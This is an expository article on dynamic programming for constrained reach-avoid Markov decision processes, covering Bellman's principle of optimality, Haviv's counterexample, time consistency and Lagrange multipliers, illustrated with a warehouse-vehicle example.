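# Dynamic programming for constrained Markov decision processes that must reach targets while avoiding unsafe states

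## What is a constrained reach-avoid problem, and how does dynamic programming work?

A reach-avoid problem is the task of steering a process into a target set before it enters an unsafe set. For example, a robot may have to cross a room without hitting anyone. When the process is random, usually no way of steering it guarantees success, so the designer sets a limit on the probability of entering the unsafe set. The constrained problem is to minimize cost, or maximize the probability of reaching the target, while keeping the risk within that limit.

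Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes and solve them with dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Dynamic programming replaces one large decision problem with many small ones, one for each state the process can occupy. A limit on the total probability of an accident is hard to handle this way because the risk allowed in one state depends on the risk taken in others, and a policy that is optimal at the start may not be optimal later.

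### Markov decision processes and policies

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states and, for each state, a finite set of actions. At every step, the decision maker observes the state s, picks an action a and incurs a cost c(s, a). The process then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property.

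Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driverless vehicle in a warehouse. It must reach a loading dock without hitting the people who work there, and it should use as little battery as possible. A toy version needs only three states: aisle, dock and collision. Suppose that in the aisle the vehicle can drive slowly or fast, with these (invented) numbers for a single step:

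| Action in the aisle | Cost | Reaches dock | Collides | Still in aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Fast | 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The trip ends at the dock or at a collision. Until then the vehicle is still in the aisle and has to choose again.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in how much information they use. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at every visit to a state. "Always drive fast" is stationary and deterministic; "toss a coin at each step and drive fast on heads" is stationary and randomised. A time-dependent policy also uses a clock: drive slowly for four steps, then fast. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. The vehicle might, for instance, toss the coin once, at the start, and repeat the resulting action for the rest of the trip. Each of these classes contains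 the one before it. (Many authors say "Markov policy" for a time-dependent one, but some keep that name for stationary policies.)

Remembering more of the history does not always improve a policy. Li and Guo (2025), in *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, prove that for every history-dependent policy in a problem with a deadline, there is a randomised time-dependent policy with the same reach-avoid probability. When the goal is to minimise expected cost without constraints, a stationary deterministic policy usually does as well as any other.

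### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Let V(s) stand for the lowest expected total cost from state s until the trip ends. The Bellman equation links the values of neighbouring states:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the cost of the best course of action is the cost of its first step plus the expected cost of continuing in the best way from wherever that step leads. In the warehouse the dock and the collision state cost nothing further, so only the value of the aisle is unknown:

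V = min( 2 + 0.75V, 3 + 0.5V )

The optimal policy is to drive fast, with an expected cost of 6. Always driving fast gives V = 3 + 0.5V, so V = 6. Taking one slow step and then driving fast would have an expected cost of 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5, which is higher. Always driving slowly gives V = 2 + 0.75V, so V = 8, and taking one fast step before driving slowly would lower this to 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

Nobody can check the cases by hand when there are thousands of states. The standard alternative is value iteration, which starts with any estimate of V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new estimate, and repeats. Starting from V = 0, the first five updates are as follows.

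| Update | Slow: 2 + 0.75V | Fast: 3 + 0.5V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

After n updates, the estimate is the lowest expected cost of a trip that stops after n steps, even if the vehicle hasn't arrived. Slow driving looks better at first because it has a lower cost per step, and a vehicle with only a step or two left incurs no penalty for failing to arrive. From the fourth update on, fast driving has the lower expected cost, and the gap between the estimate and the true value of 6 halves with each update.

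The estimates converge because, whichever action the vehicle takes, the trip ends at that step with probability at least 0.25, so at most three quarters of the error in the old estimate carries over to the new one. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) gives the general version: errors shrink over every m steps if, from every state, the probability of finishing within m steps is at least some fixed positive number. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the aim is to reach a final state at the lowest expected cost. A reach-avoid problem takes this form when entering either the target or the unsafe set counts as finishing.

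Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give the fullest classical treatment in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. They call a stationary policy proper if the process finishes with probability one from every starting state under that policy. When every stationary policy is proper, the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two estimates, measured with suitable weights, by at least a fixed factor. Value iteration then converges geometrically from any starting estimate. They also prove convergence, but not at a geometric rate, when some stationary policies are not proper, provided that each of those has infinite cost from some state. Neither result covers a process that can continue forever at no cost, which needs separate treatment.

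### Cost and risk obey the same recursion

So far, we have treated a collision only as a way for the trip to end. To account for safety, we divide the states into a target set T, an unsafe set U, and the remaining states E, which are transient, meaning that the process eventually leaves them for good. The stopping time τ is random and is the first time the process enters T or U. For a policy π and a starting state s, the expected cost V(s) is the expected sum of the step costs until τ, and the risk W(s) is the probability that the process enters U rather than T at time τ.

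Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, showed that the two obey recursions of the same form. Fix a stationary policy under which the process always leaves E in the end. Let Q be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities among the transient states, R the vector of expected one-step costs, and K the vector of probabilities of entering the unsafe set in one step. Then

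V = QV + R

W = QW + K

The second line (Wisniewski and Bujorianu write S instead of W) covers two ways of reaching the unsafe set from a transient state. The process either enters it at once, with the probability listed in K, or moves to another transient state and enters it later. A step into the target adds nothing to the risk. Formally, risk is another cost, incurred when the process enters U.

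Both equations have explicit solutions, V = GR and W = GK, where G = I + Q + Q² + … and I is the identity matrix. Entry (i, j) of G is the expected number of visits to transient state j before the trip ends, starting from transient state i. The warehouse has only one transient state, the aisle, so G is a single number. Under fast driving, the vehicle spends an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 steps in the aisle, which gives a cost of 2 × 3 = 6 and a risk of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. Under slow driving, it spends an average of 4 steps there, which gives a cost of 4 × 2 = 8 and a risk of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

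Because the equations for cost and risk have the same form, value iteration for cost also works for risk once K replaces R. Minimising over policies then gives the safest policy, which in the warehouse is to drive slowly. Minimising either cost or risk alone is routine dynamic programming, but the two minimisations give different actions in the same state, and neither specifies how to trade cost against risk.

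### Two constrained problems

One way to combine them is to minimise cost within a risk budget w, the largest risk allowed from the initial state s₀:

minimise V(s₀) over policies, subject to W(s₀) ≤ w.

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, study a version of this problem that imposes the limit from every transient state, not only the initial one. This difference matters a good deal for whether dynamic programming applies. Pan and colleagues instead constrain success, seeking the lowest cost with a reach-avoid probability of at least p.

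Suppose the risk limit in the warehouse example is w = 0.1. Fast driving has a risk of 0.20, which breaks the limit. Slow driving is the only stationary deterministic policy that satisfies it, at a cost of 8. Other policies satisfy the limit at a lower cost. Driving slowly for four steps and fast from then on has a risk of about 0.09 and a cost of about 7.37. Driving fast with probability 3/13 at every step, and slowly otherwise, has a risk of exactly 0.1 and an expected cost of 7.25. So under a constraint, randomizing can lower the expected cost even in a model with only one decision to make.

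In the least-cost problem, a policy can also lower its expected cost by causing an accident, because costs stop at τ whichever set the process enters. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example in which doing nothing has zero cost and is certain to be unsafe, while acting has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the unique best policy is to toss a fair coin, act on heads and do nothing on tails. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot that had to arrive safely with probability 0.6, the robot under the standard method sometimes abandoned the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route. Counting only the costs of safe runs, as the paper proposes, reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. The criticism seems right where an accident is irreversible,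 since a crashed vehicle's battery use no longer matters, but most of the literature keeps the simpler objective.

The other standard problem leaves cost out. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, set a safety level δ, the smallest allowed probability of never entering the unsafe set, and ask for the greatest chance of arriving:

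maximise P(reach T before U) over policies, subject to P(never enter U) ≥ δ.

A safety level δ is equivalent to a risk budget w, with δ = 1 − w. If every policy eventually ends the trip, the problem is trivial because the probability of arriving is one minus the risk. The safest policy is then also the most likely to arrive, and the constraint only determines whether the problem has a solution. The problem is no longer trivial when the process can stay out of both the target and unsafe sets forever. For example, if the vehicle has a third action, parking in the aisle, it can be perfectly safe without ever arriving. With δ = 0.98, slow driving (0.96 safe) no longer qualifies, so the vehicle has to abandon some trips to meet the required safety level.

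### Why the state must show whether an accident has happened

In the warehouse model a collision is final, but in many systems the process can leave the unsafe set. An office that reaches 26 °C instead of the intended 23 °C has broken a comfort limit, and an hour later it may be comfortable again. The safety constraint still applies to the whole run, so one visit to the unsafe set at any time makes the run unsafe. Dynamic programming uses only the current state, which in these systems does not show whether such a visit has taken place.

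Whether the vehicle has already hit something can change the best action. Suppose it could keep driving after a collision. Once it has hit something, more caution cannot make the run safe, so it may as well drive fast to save battery, but until then caution can still keep the run safe. A policy whose only input is "aisle" cannot distinguish the two cases.

There are two remedies. One is to make the unsafe set absorbing, which means that the process can never leave it, so that being outside the set at the end proves that the run was safe throughout. The other is to add a flag to the state. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, write it as a binary variable b, which starts at 1 if the initial state is safe and follows the rule

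b at step k + 1 = (b at step k) × (1 if the new state is safe, otherwise 0).

Once b drops to 0, it stays there, so the probability that the whole run is safe equals the expected value of b at the final step. Dynamic programming can handle this expected value because it depends only on the final state. Adding b at most doubles the number of states.

Li and Guo also add information to the state, but for a different purpose. In their problem the obstacles move, as other aircraft and storms do along a flight path, so the rules of the process change with time. Adding the step count to the state gives a process with fixed rules, and a time-dependent policy for the original process is a stationary policy for the enlarged one. Whether a policy counts as stationary therefore depends on what the modeller has put into the state. Omidi and colleagues point this out about earlier work by Ávila and Junca,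 whose policies are stationary only after the flag is added to the state.

### Unichain and multichain processes

Absorbing sets put reach-avoid problems into a class that much of the theory of Markov decision processes leaves aside. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if a process that starts there is certain to come back, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states form recurrent classes, groups within which the process can travel from any state to any other and which it can never leave. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, call a Markov decision process unichain if every deterministic stationary policy produces a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states besides. By the definition that Misra and colleagues use, the process is multichain if some policy produces two or more. (Lee and Ryu apply "multichain" more broadly,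 so that it includes the unichain case.)

A reach-avoid problem with an absorbing target and an absorbing unsafe set is multichain under every policy. No path leads from the dock to a collision or back, so each is its own recurrent class. If the warehouse instead sent out a new vehicle after every trip, whether the trip ended at the dock or in a collision, all three states would belong to one recurrent class, and the long-run frequency of collisions would not depend on where the first vehicle started.

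We can measure this difference by the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step from a given starting state. In a unichain process, as Lee and Ryu note, any fixed stationary policy has the same gain from every state. Suppose the original vehicle earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the dock and 0 for every other step. Under fast driving from the aisle, the probability of being at the dock is 0.4 after one step, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three, and it approaches 0.8, so the average reward also approaches 0.8. Omidi and colleagues prove that this holds in general: when the target and unsafe sets are both absorbing, the gain from a state equals the probability of reaching the target from that state. For the fast vehicle, the gain is 1 from the dock, 0 from a collision and 0.8 from the aisle, and these values remain different however long the vehicle runs.

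## When does Bellman's principle of optimality fail?

Without a risk limit, driving fast is the optimal policy for the warehouse vehicle at the start of a trip and remains optimal after ten steps in the aisle. Bellman called this property the principle of optimality and built dynamic programming on it. The principle can fail when total risk is limited, even in a problem with a single decision.

### Two claims in one principle

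In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) offered the principle as an intuition and derived his equations from it. He wrote that for an optimal policy, "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are", all later decisions "must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state" that results. Eric Denardo's 1982 textbook uses almost the same wording, with "node" for state and "arc" for decision. But Denardo thought the name misleading because it suggests "a fundamental truth, not a consequence of more primitive things" (quoted in Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011, *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*).

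Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the values of the states satisfy the Bellman equation, and a policy that is optimal from the initial state is also optimal from every state it can reach.

Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, proved that some policy is optimal for all states simultaneously if a better return from later states can never worsen the return now. Expected total cost meets this condition, called monotonicity. Even then, as Porteus (1975) pointed out in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, an optimal policy can prescribe a foolish action in a state that the process reaches with probability zero, since the mistake adds nothing to the expected cost. The claim that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state must therefore be limited to states that the process reaches with positive probability.

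The principle still holds when a constraint applies to each decision separately. In one of Bellman's examples, the decision has to lie between zero and the current value of the state, so he only had to take the maximum over the permitted decisions. A limit on total risk, however, applies to the sum over everything that might happen, and no single step of Bellman's equation contains that sum.

### A counterexample with one decision

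The standard counterexample comes from *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996). The version below, by Misra and colleagues, is in terms of cost and risk.

From state i, where there is no decision to make, the process moves to chain 1 or to state j, each with probability 0.5. At j, the decision maker chooses action a, which leads to chain 2 at a cost of 20, or action b, which leads to chain 3 at a cost of 10. Chain 1 costs nothing. Each chain is a part of the state space that the process cannot leave, and each contains an unsafe set. The probability of entering that set is 0.2 in chain 1, 0.05 in chain 2 and 0.1 in chain 3. A process that avoids it has reached the target. The risk budget is w = 0.125.

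| Start | Action at j | Expected cost | Risk | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | a | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | Yes |
| i | b | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | No |
| j | a | 20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| j | b | 10 | 0.1 | Yes |

A decision maker who starts at i must choose action a at j. Randomising does not help, because choosing b with probability q gives a risk of 0.125 + 0.025q, which exceeds the budget for any q above zero. A decision maker who starts at j would choose b, which is within the budget at half the cost. So the policy that is optimal from i is not optimal from j, although it leads to j half the time. It is also the only policy that stays within the budget from i, so the principle cannot be saved by choosing a different optimal policy from i.

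Haviv's original version has the same arithmetic but uses long-run rewards instead of costs. The process earns nothing in chain 1, 10 dollars per step in chain 2 and 20 dollars per step in chain 3. The figures 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 are the shares of time it spends in bad states, and the constraint limits the expected share to at most 0.125.

Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards, so it would treat j first. If it applies the limit of 0.125 there, it selects b. The risk from i is then 0.15, and no decision at i can reduce it. Misra and colleagues describe the likely result of naive dynamic programming as a conservative solution, one that is feasible but has a higher cost than necessary. In this example, the policy instead breaks the limit. Imposing the limit from every transient state, as Misra and colleagues do in their general problem, does not help either. The limit at i still forces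 a, even for a process that starts at j and will never visit i, for which b would meet the limit at lower cost.

### Why the risk in chain 1 matters at j

Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the risk from i. That leaves 0.025 of the budget for the half of the runs that go to j, so the risk from j can be at most 0.05. At j, the decision maker has to be more careful because of the risk in chain 1, even though the process can no longer enter that chain.

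If we replace the 0.2 in chain 1 with an unknown risk r, the limit from i requires W(j) ≤ 0.25 − r, so b is permissible only if r is at most 0.15. The best action at j therefore depends on r, even though r has no effect on what can happen after j.

The expected cost from i, by contrast, is half the cost of chain 1 plus half the cost from j, so reducing the cost at j lowers the total whatever the cost of chain 1. We can minimise a sum by minimising each branch separately, but we cannot keep a sum within a limit that way, because the amount one branch may use depends on how much the others have used. In Denardo's terms, monotonicity fails. If we give every policy that breaks the limit an infinite cost, reducing the cost at j from 20 to 10 raises the cost at i from 10 to infinity.

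Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, describe the same difficulty for problems with a fixed number of stages and a limit on an expected value or a probability at the final stage. Such a problem can have an optimal rule that uses only the current state to choose each action. But the rule is computed for one initial state and one constraint level, and a decision maker who changes either has to recompute it.

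Bellman's principle still holds when the risk budget is zero. If the risk from i is zero, it is also zero from every state the process can reach, so the limit is the same everywhere and dynamic programming only has to exclude actions that could lead to an accident. The principle can fail when some risk is allowed, because that risk has to be divided among the branches.

### Long-run averages in a unichain process

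Haviv's result is about multichain processes, and the conflict disappears in a unichain process with long-run average costs. Suppose a new vehicle sets out from i after every trip, as in the warehouse variant, and all trips take the same time. In the long run, 12.5% of trips end in an accident under action a and 15% under action b, even if the first trip began at j. Someone at j can no longer ignore chain 1, because half of all later trips will go there.

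In a unichain process, a stationary policy has the same average cost and the same long-run risk from every starting state. The same stationary policies therefore satisfy the risk limit from every state, and whichever of them is best from one state is best from all.

Misra and colleagues note that much of the work on reinforcement learning with constraints assumes a unichain process, which is why the counterexample has not affected that work. A reach-avoid problem with an absorbing target and an absorbing unsafe set never satisfies that assumption. A multichain problem may have no single policy that is optimal from every state, but it can still be possible to compute an optimal policy. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gives an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under limits on visit frequencies, and drops the earlier requirement that every deterministic stationary policy have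 at most one recurrent class.

The unichain assumption helps only with long-run averages, however. Take the version with repeated trips and let each trip count γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The limit now applies to the weighted average risk, and it is still 0.125. From i, every trip has a risk of at least 0.125, so the decision maker has to choose a each time. From j, choosing b on the first trip and a on all later ones gives a risk of

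(1 − γ) × 0.1 + γ × 0.125,

which is below 0.125 for every γ < 1. Someone who starts at j will therefore choose b at least once, which someone who started at i could not do. The closer γ is to 1, the less the first trip counts and the less the disagreement is worth, but it vanishes only when there is no discounting at all.

A deadline has a similar effect. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, give a two-step example. We can think of their constraint as a safety score that must average at least 0.5 per run. The first step scores nothing and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. At B, the run ends with a score of 0 and no reward. At A, the decision maker can take a score of 1 and no reward, or a score of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Only the first option meets the requirement from the start, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Someone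 who applies the same requirement at A alone will take the second option, because it scores 0.5 and earns the reward, but the average from the start then drops to 0.25. Because the run ends after two steps, it doesn't matter whether the process could later have travelled between A and B.

### Squander or save

In Haviv's example, the risk on another branch makes the decision maker more careful at j than they would need to be if they started there. Chong and colleagues use a lottery to illustrate that the opposite can also happen.

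With a small probability ε, a person wins the lottery and then chooses whether to squander the money or save it. Otherwise, the person chooses whether to buy a yacht. Each choice leads to a chain with its own level of enjoyment and share of time spent broke, and the expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. A person who loses the lottery and buys the yacht is broke 40% of the time. Because losing is so likely, buying the yacht would violate the constraint, so a person who loses doesn't buy it and is broke 20% of the time.

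Since nearly everyone is now well below the limit, the few winners can use what is left over. The limit on the overall average requires

(1 − ε) × 0.2 + ε × (share for winners) ≤ 0.3,

so the winners' share can be as high as 0.2 + 0.1/ε. Once ε is below 1/8, this is more than 1, and winners could be broke all the time without breaking the limit. (Chong and colleagues give 1/11 as the point below which squandering is optimal.) If one person in a hundred wins and every winner is ruined, the overall average is still only 0.208. A person who started out as a winner under the same limit of 0.3 would have to save.

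The example depends partly on its restriction to deterministic policies. If losers could toss a coin and buy the yacht on heads, they would use up almost all of the spare allowance themselves. Squandering would then be optimal for winners only if it gave more enjoyment per unit of risk than the yacht does. But the problem remains, because an action in a very unlikely state has almost no effect on the average risk, however dangerous the action is. For example, suppose a delivery robot enters a particular corridor on one trip in a hundred. If its other trips are safe enough, a limit on average risk does not restrict how recklessly it may drive there.

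Here naive dynamic programming would be conservative. It would apply the limit of 0.3 to winners and make them save, although the limit applied from the start allows them to squander. A designer cannot correct the method's error just by tightening or loosening the budget, because the direction of the error depends on what happens on the other branches.

### Time consistency

Researchers in economics and risk-averse planning study the same problem, which they call time consistency. A policy is time-consistent if it remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that the choice made in any state ignore "scenarios which we already know cannot happen". Chain 1 is such a scenario once the process is at j, so the plan to choose a is not time-consistent.

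Shapiro considers this requirement close to Bellman's principle but not identical to it, and in one of his examples only one of the principle's two claims holds. A decision maker wants to minimise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, at each stage. The decision maker must choose thresholds at the start to separate these outcomes from the rest. Shapiro can then write valid dynamic programming equations for all the later stages. But the best thresholds depend on every scenario that was possible at the start, so the later decisions depend on scenarios that have since become impossible, and the policy is not time-consistent.

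Chong and colleagues prove a similar result for constrained problems. If the objective includes a suitable penalty for risk, the Bellman equation holds at every state that the optimal policy can reach. But the policy may be too cautious or too risky if the problem starts in one of those states with the original risk limit.

They trace the wider problem to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in 1955–56 about people whose preferences change over time. Haviv's decision maker, by contrast, keeps the same preferences and the same limit throughout, and only the starting state changes. Time inconsistency can also arise without any constraint. In *Time-inconsistent singular control problems* (2025), the controller discounts future costs non-exponentially and pushes the process back whenever it reaches a threshold. The best threshold generally depends on where the process starts, and the process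 soon moves, so the original threshold stops being optimal. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) examines which discount functions would avoid time inconsistency.

A decision maker with an inconsistent plan has two options on arriving at j. The first, which economists call precommitment, is to keep to the plan and choose a. The total risk from i is then 0.125, as planned. The second, which they call naive behaviour, is to solve the problem again with the original limit and choose b. The naive decision maker satisfies the limit in each problem solved, first at i and then at j, but still runs a risk of 0.15 from i. A controller that replans at every step with the same risk limit behaves this way. A planner at i who foresees the switch to b cannot meet the limit.

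Shapiro adds that an inconsistent policy is still possible. A designer can program a vehicle to choose a at j, so the question is whether the vehicle should make that choice.

### Which action is right at j?

Consistency alone cannot settle this, because whether a policy is consistent depends on how we judge its later decisions. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, make this point about risk measures, which summarise an uncertain loss in one number. For almost any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they can construct measures for the later stages that make it time-consistent. Later measures that combine into the original one would be a more natural choice, but within the large class they consider, these exist only for the expected value and the worst case. In Haviv's example, the standard for judging decisions at j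 is a numerical limit. If the limit is 0.125, action a is needlessly costly, and if it is 0.05, a is the only permissible choice.

According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv thinks b is plainly the sensible action at j and blames the form of the constraint for excluding it. He would prefer a limit that every run has to satisfy, although he acknowledges that no policy in his own example could meet one. His view has a good intuition behind it. *Risk averse stochastic programming* interprets Bellman's principle as the idea that decision makers should not regret their earlier decisions. Someone at j who has to incur a cost of 20 because of an earlier plan, when a cost of 10 would achieve an acceptable level of safety, has reason to regret that plan.

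The argument for a is that the designer promised an accident probability of at most 0.125 over all runs that start at i. If 1,000 vehicles start at i, about 500 enter chain 1, and 100 of those have accidents. The other 500 reach j, where 25 have accidents under a and 50 under b. The total is 125 accidents under a, which meets the limit, and 150 under b, which exceeds it. The accident probability from j has to be below 0.125 because the probability in chain 1 is above 0.125 and no choice of action can reduce it.

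On this view, Bellman's principle has not really failed. Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, argued that other writers had misconstrued the principle by ignoring the special features of the model for which Bellman stated it. In that model, a decision maker needs to know only the current state. Under a risk limit set at i, a decision maker at j also needs to know how much of the allowed risk remains. Chong and colleagues show that a is optimal at j for a problem with the limit reduced to 0.05, and they ask why the principle should require a to be optimal for the original problem.

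But they also call Haviv's concern legitimate and conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions, which would exclude chain 1 from the count and make b optimal from both i and j. Misra and colleagues also want to avoid a limit that changes with past outcomes, because a safety guarantee should not depend on those outcomes. They treat the problem as a game and also arrive at b. Neither proposal reduces the number of accidents, though. Choosing b at j still leads to 150 accidents per 1,000 departures, whether or not we count the ones in chain 1.

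If the budget limits risk from the initial state, action a seems clearly right at j. The arguments for b are better understood as arguments for setting a different limit, and the lottery is a stronger argument for that than Haviv's example. In Haviv's example, the extra care at j compensates for a danger that nobody can avoid, whereas in the lottery, the caution of most people offsets the ruin of a few. A designer who wants to protect whoever ends up in an unlikely state needs a limit for that state as well as one for the start. In Haviv's example, adding a limit of 0.125 at j would change nothing, because a already satisfies it, and no limit at j can make b compatible with a risk of 0.125 from i.

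## How does a Lagrange multiplier make dynamic programming usable again?

A Lagrange multiplier lets dynamic programming handle a limit on total risk by moving the limit into the objective. The designer replaces the limit w with a penalty of λ per unit of risk and looks for the policy that minimizes total cost plus λ times total risk.

### A price for risk

For a policy π that starts from s₀, the Lagrangian is

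L(π, λ) = V(s₀) + λ(W(s₀) − w), with λ ≥ 0.

It has only one multiplier, which belongs to the initial state because the limit applies there. For a fixed λ, the term −λw is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best, so the decision maker only has to minimise V + λW. Cost and risk obey the same recursion, so their weighted sum obeys it too. Let k(s, a) be the probability that action a takes the process from s straight into the unsafe set. The step cost is then c + λk, and the Bellman equation is

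J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + λk(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states outside the target and unsafe sets. Nothing in this equation refers to the budget or to other branches. Value iteration solves it in the usual way, and Bellman's principle holds again: for a fixed λ, a policy that is optimal from s₀ is also optimal from every state it can reach.

In the warehouse, the equation becomes J = min(2 + 0.01λ + 0.75J, 3 + 0.1λ + 0.5J). Always driving slowly gives a total of 8 + 0.04λ, and always driving fast gives 6 + 0.2λ. Driving fast is better when λ is below 12.5, and driving slowly is better above that. An outer search then looks for the right λ, raising it if the best policy at the current value is too risky and lowering it if that policy is safer than it needs to be.

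### Weak duality and the duality gap

The dual function q(λ) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. If a policy is within the budget, W − w is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is no higher than its cost. Hence q(λ) never exceeds the cost of any policy within the budget, and every λ gives a lower bound on the constrained optimum. This result, called weak duality, needs no assumptions about the process. The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and the highest of these bounds.

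Suppose the warehouse budget is again 0.1. At λ = 12.5 the two actions tie, so every policy has V + 12.5W = 8.5, however it mixes or alternates between them. Subtracting 12.5 × 0.1 gives q = 7.25. So no policy within the budget can have V below 7.25, even if it remembers its full history. Driving fast with probability 3/13 at every step gives V = 7.25, so it is optimal and there is no duality gap.

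The search for λ is easy because q is the minimum of a set of straight lines, one for each policy. This makes q concave, so any local peak is the highest point. Each line has slope W − w, the policy's risk minus the budget. If the current best policy's risk exceeds the budget, q is still rising and the search should move to a larger λ.

The search also needs an upper end to its range, which strict feasibility (Slater's condition) provides. A strictly feasible policy has a risk below the budget with room to spare. When one exists, Schmid and colleagues start their search between zero and

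(cost of the safest policy − lowest possible cost) / (w − lowest possible risk).

When the multiplier is above this value, a policy that breaks the limit cannot reduce cost enough to offset the penalty for its extra risk. In the warehouse example, the formula gives (8 − 6)/(0.1 − 0.04), or about 33. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes the condition as mild in practice, since designers usually know of some policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin.

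Without strict feasibility, the method can break down when there are infinitely many policies. In a border case that Schmid and colleagues sketch, some policies come arbitrarily close to the required safety at a cost of C, but meeting it exactly costs C + δ. However large λ is, a policy close enough to the requirement incurs an arbitrarily small penalty. The bound therefore never rises above C, which leaves a gap of δ.

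### The price at which a beats b

In the two-branch example, a decision maker at j compares 20 + 0.05λ for action a with 10 + 0.1λ for action b. Action a has a cost 10 higher and a risk 0.05 lower, so it is at least as good as b when λ is 200 or more. Chain 1 does not affect this comparison, because its risk charge is the same for both actions. It affects the decision only through the outer search, which must find a λ that keeps the total risk from i within the budget.

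Starting from i, the dual function is

q(λ) = min(10 + 0.125λ, 5 + 0.15λ) − wλ.

Its shape depends on the budget:

| Budget w | q(λ) for λ up to 200 | q(λ) for λ from 200 | Best bound | Constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 + 0.03λ | 10 + 0.005λ | Grows without limit | None: every policy is too risky |
| 0.125 | 5 + 0.025λ | 10 | 10, at every λ ≥ 200 | 10, with action a |
| 0.14 | 5 + 0.01λ | 10 − 0.015λ | 7, at λ = 200 | 7, with b chosen 60% of the time |

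Action a uses the whole original budget of 0.125, and no policy is strictly feasible. The formula for the upper end of the search would therefore divide by zero, and every λ from 200 up is optimal. There is still no duality gap, and for any λ above 200 the Bellman equation gives the correct action, a.

The optimal policies for starting at i and starting at j still choose different actions at j. For a vehicle that starts at j with the original budget, the optimal multiplier is 0. A vehicle that starts at i with λ = 250 will choose a at j only if it keeps that multiplier instead of calculating a new one there. Bellman's principle holds for a fixed multiplier, but the optimal multiplier depends on the starting state.

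### Why the right price may not give the right policy

A risk budget of 0.14 is strictly feasible, and the optimal multiplier is exactly 200, where a and b tie. A program that solves the Bellman equation and then picks any minimising action may return a, which has a cost of 10 when 7 is achievable, or b, which has a risk of 0.15 and exceeds the budget. Adjusting the multiplier does not help, because the program always returns b at 199 and a at 201. The optimal policy chooses b with probability 0.6 and a otherwise, which gives a risk of 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.14 and a cost of 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7.

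The problem is general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, when there is no duality gap, every optimal policy also optimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. But policies that are wasteful or break the limit can optimise it too. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls it "defective" to fix a multiplier, even the optimal one, and treat what remains as a standard Markov decision process. The designer still has to use the budget to choose among the policies that tie at the optimal multiplier.

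### Which problems have no gap?

Whether there is a gap depends on which policies we allow. If the decision maker at j cannot randomise, the best policy for a budget of 0.14 is a, which has a cost of 10. The bound is still 7, so the gap is 3.

The reason is visible if we plot each policy as a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. Minimising V + λW means raising a line of slope −λ from below until it touches a point. The line never first touches a point that lies above the segment joining two others. The deterministic policies in the example are the points (0.125, 10) and (0.15, 5). Randomising between them achieves every point on the segment that joins them, including the optimum at (0.14, 7).

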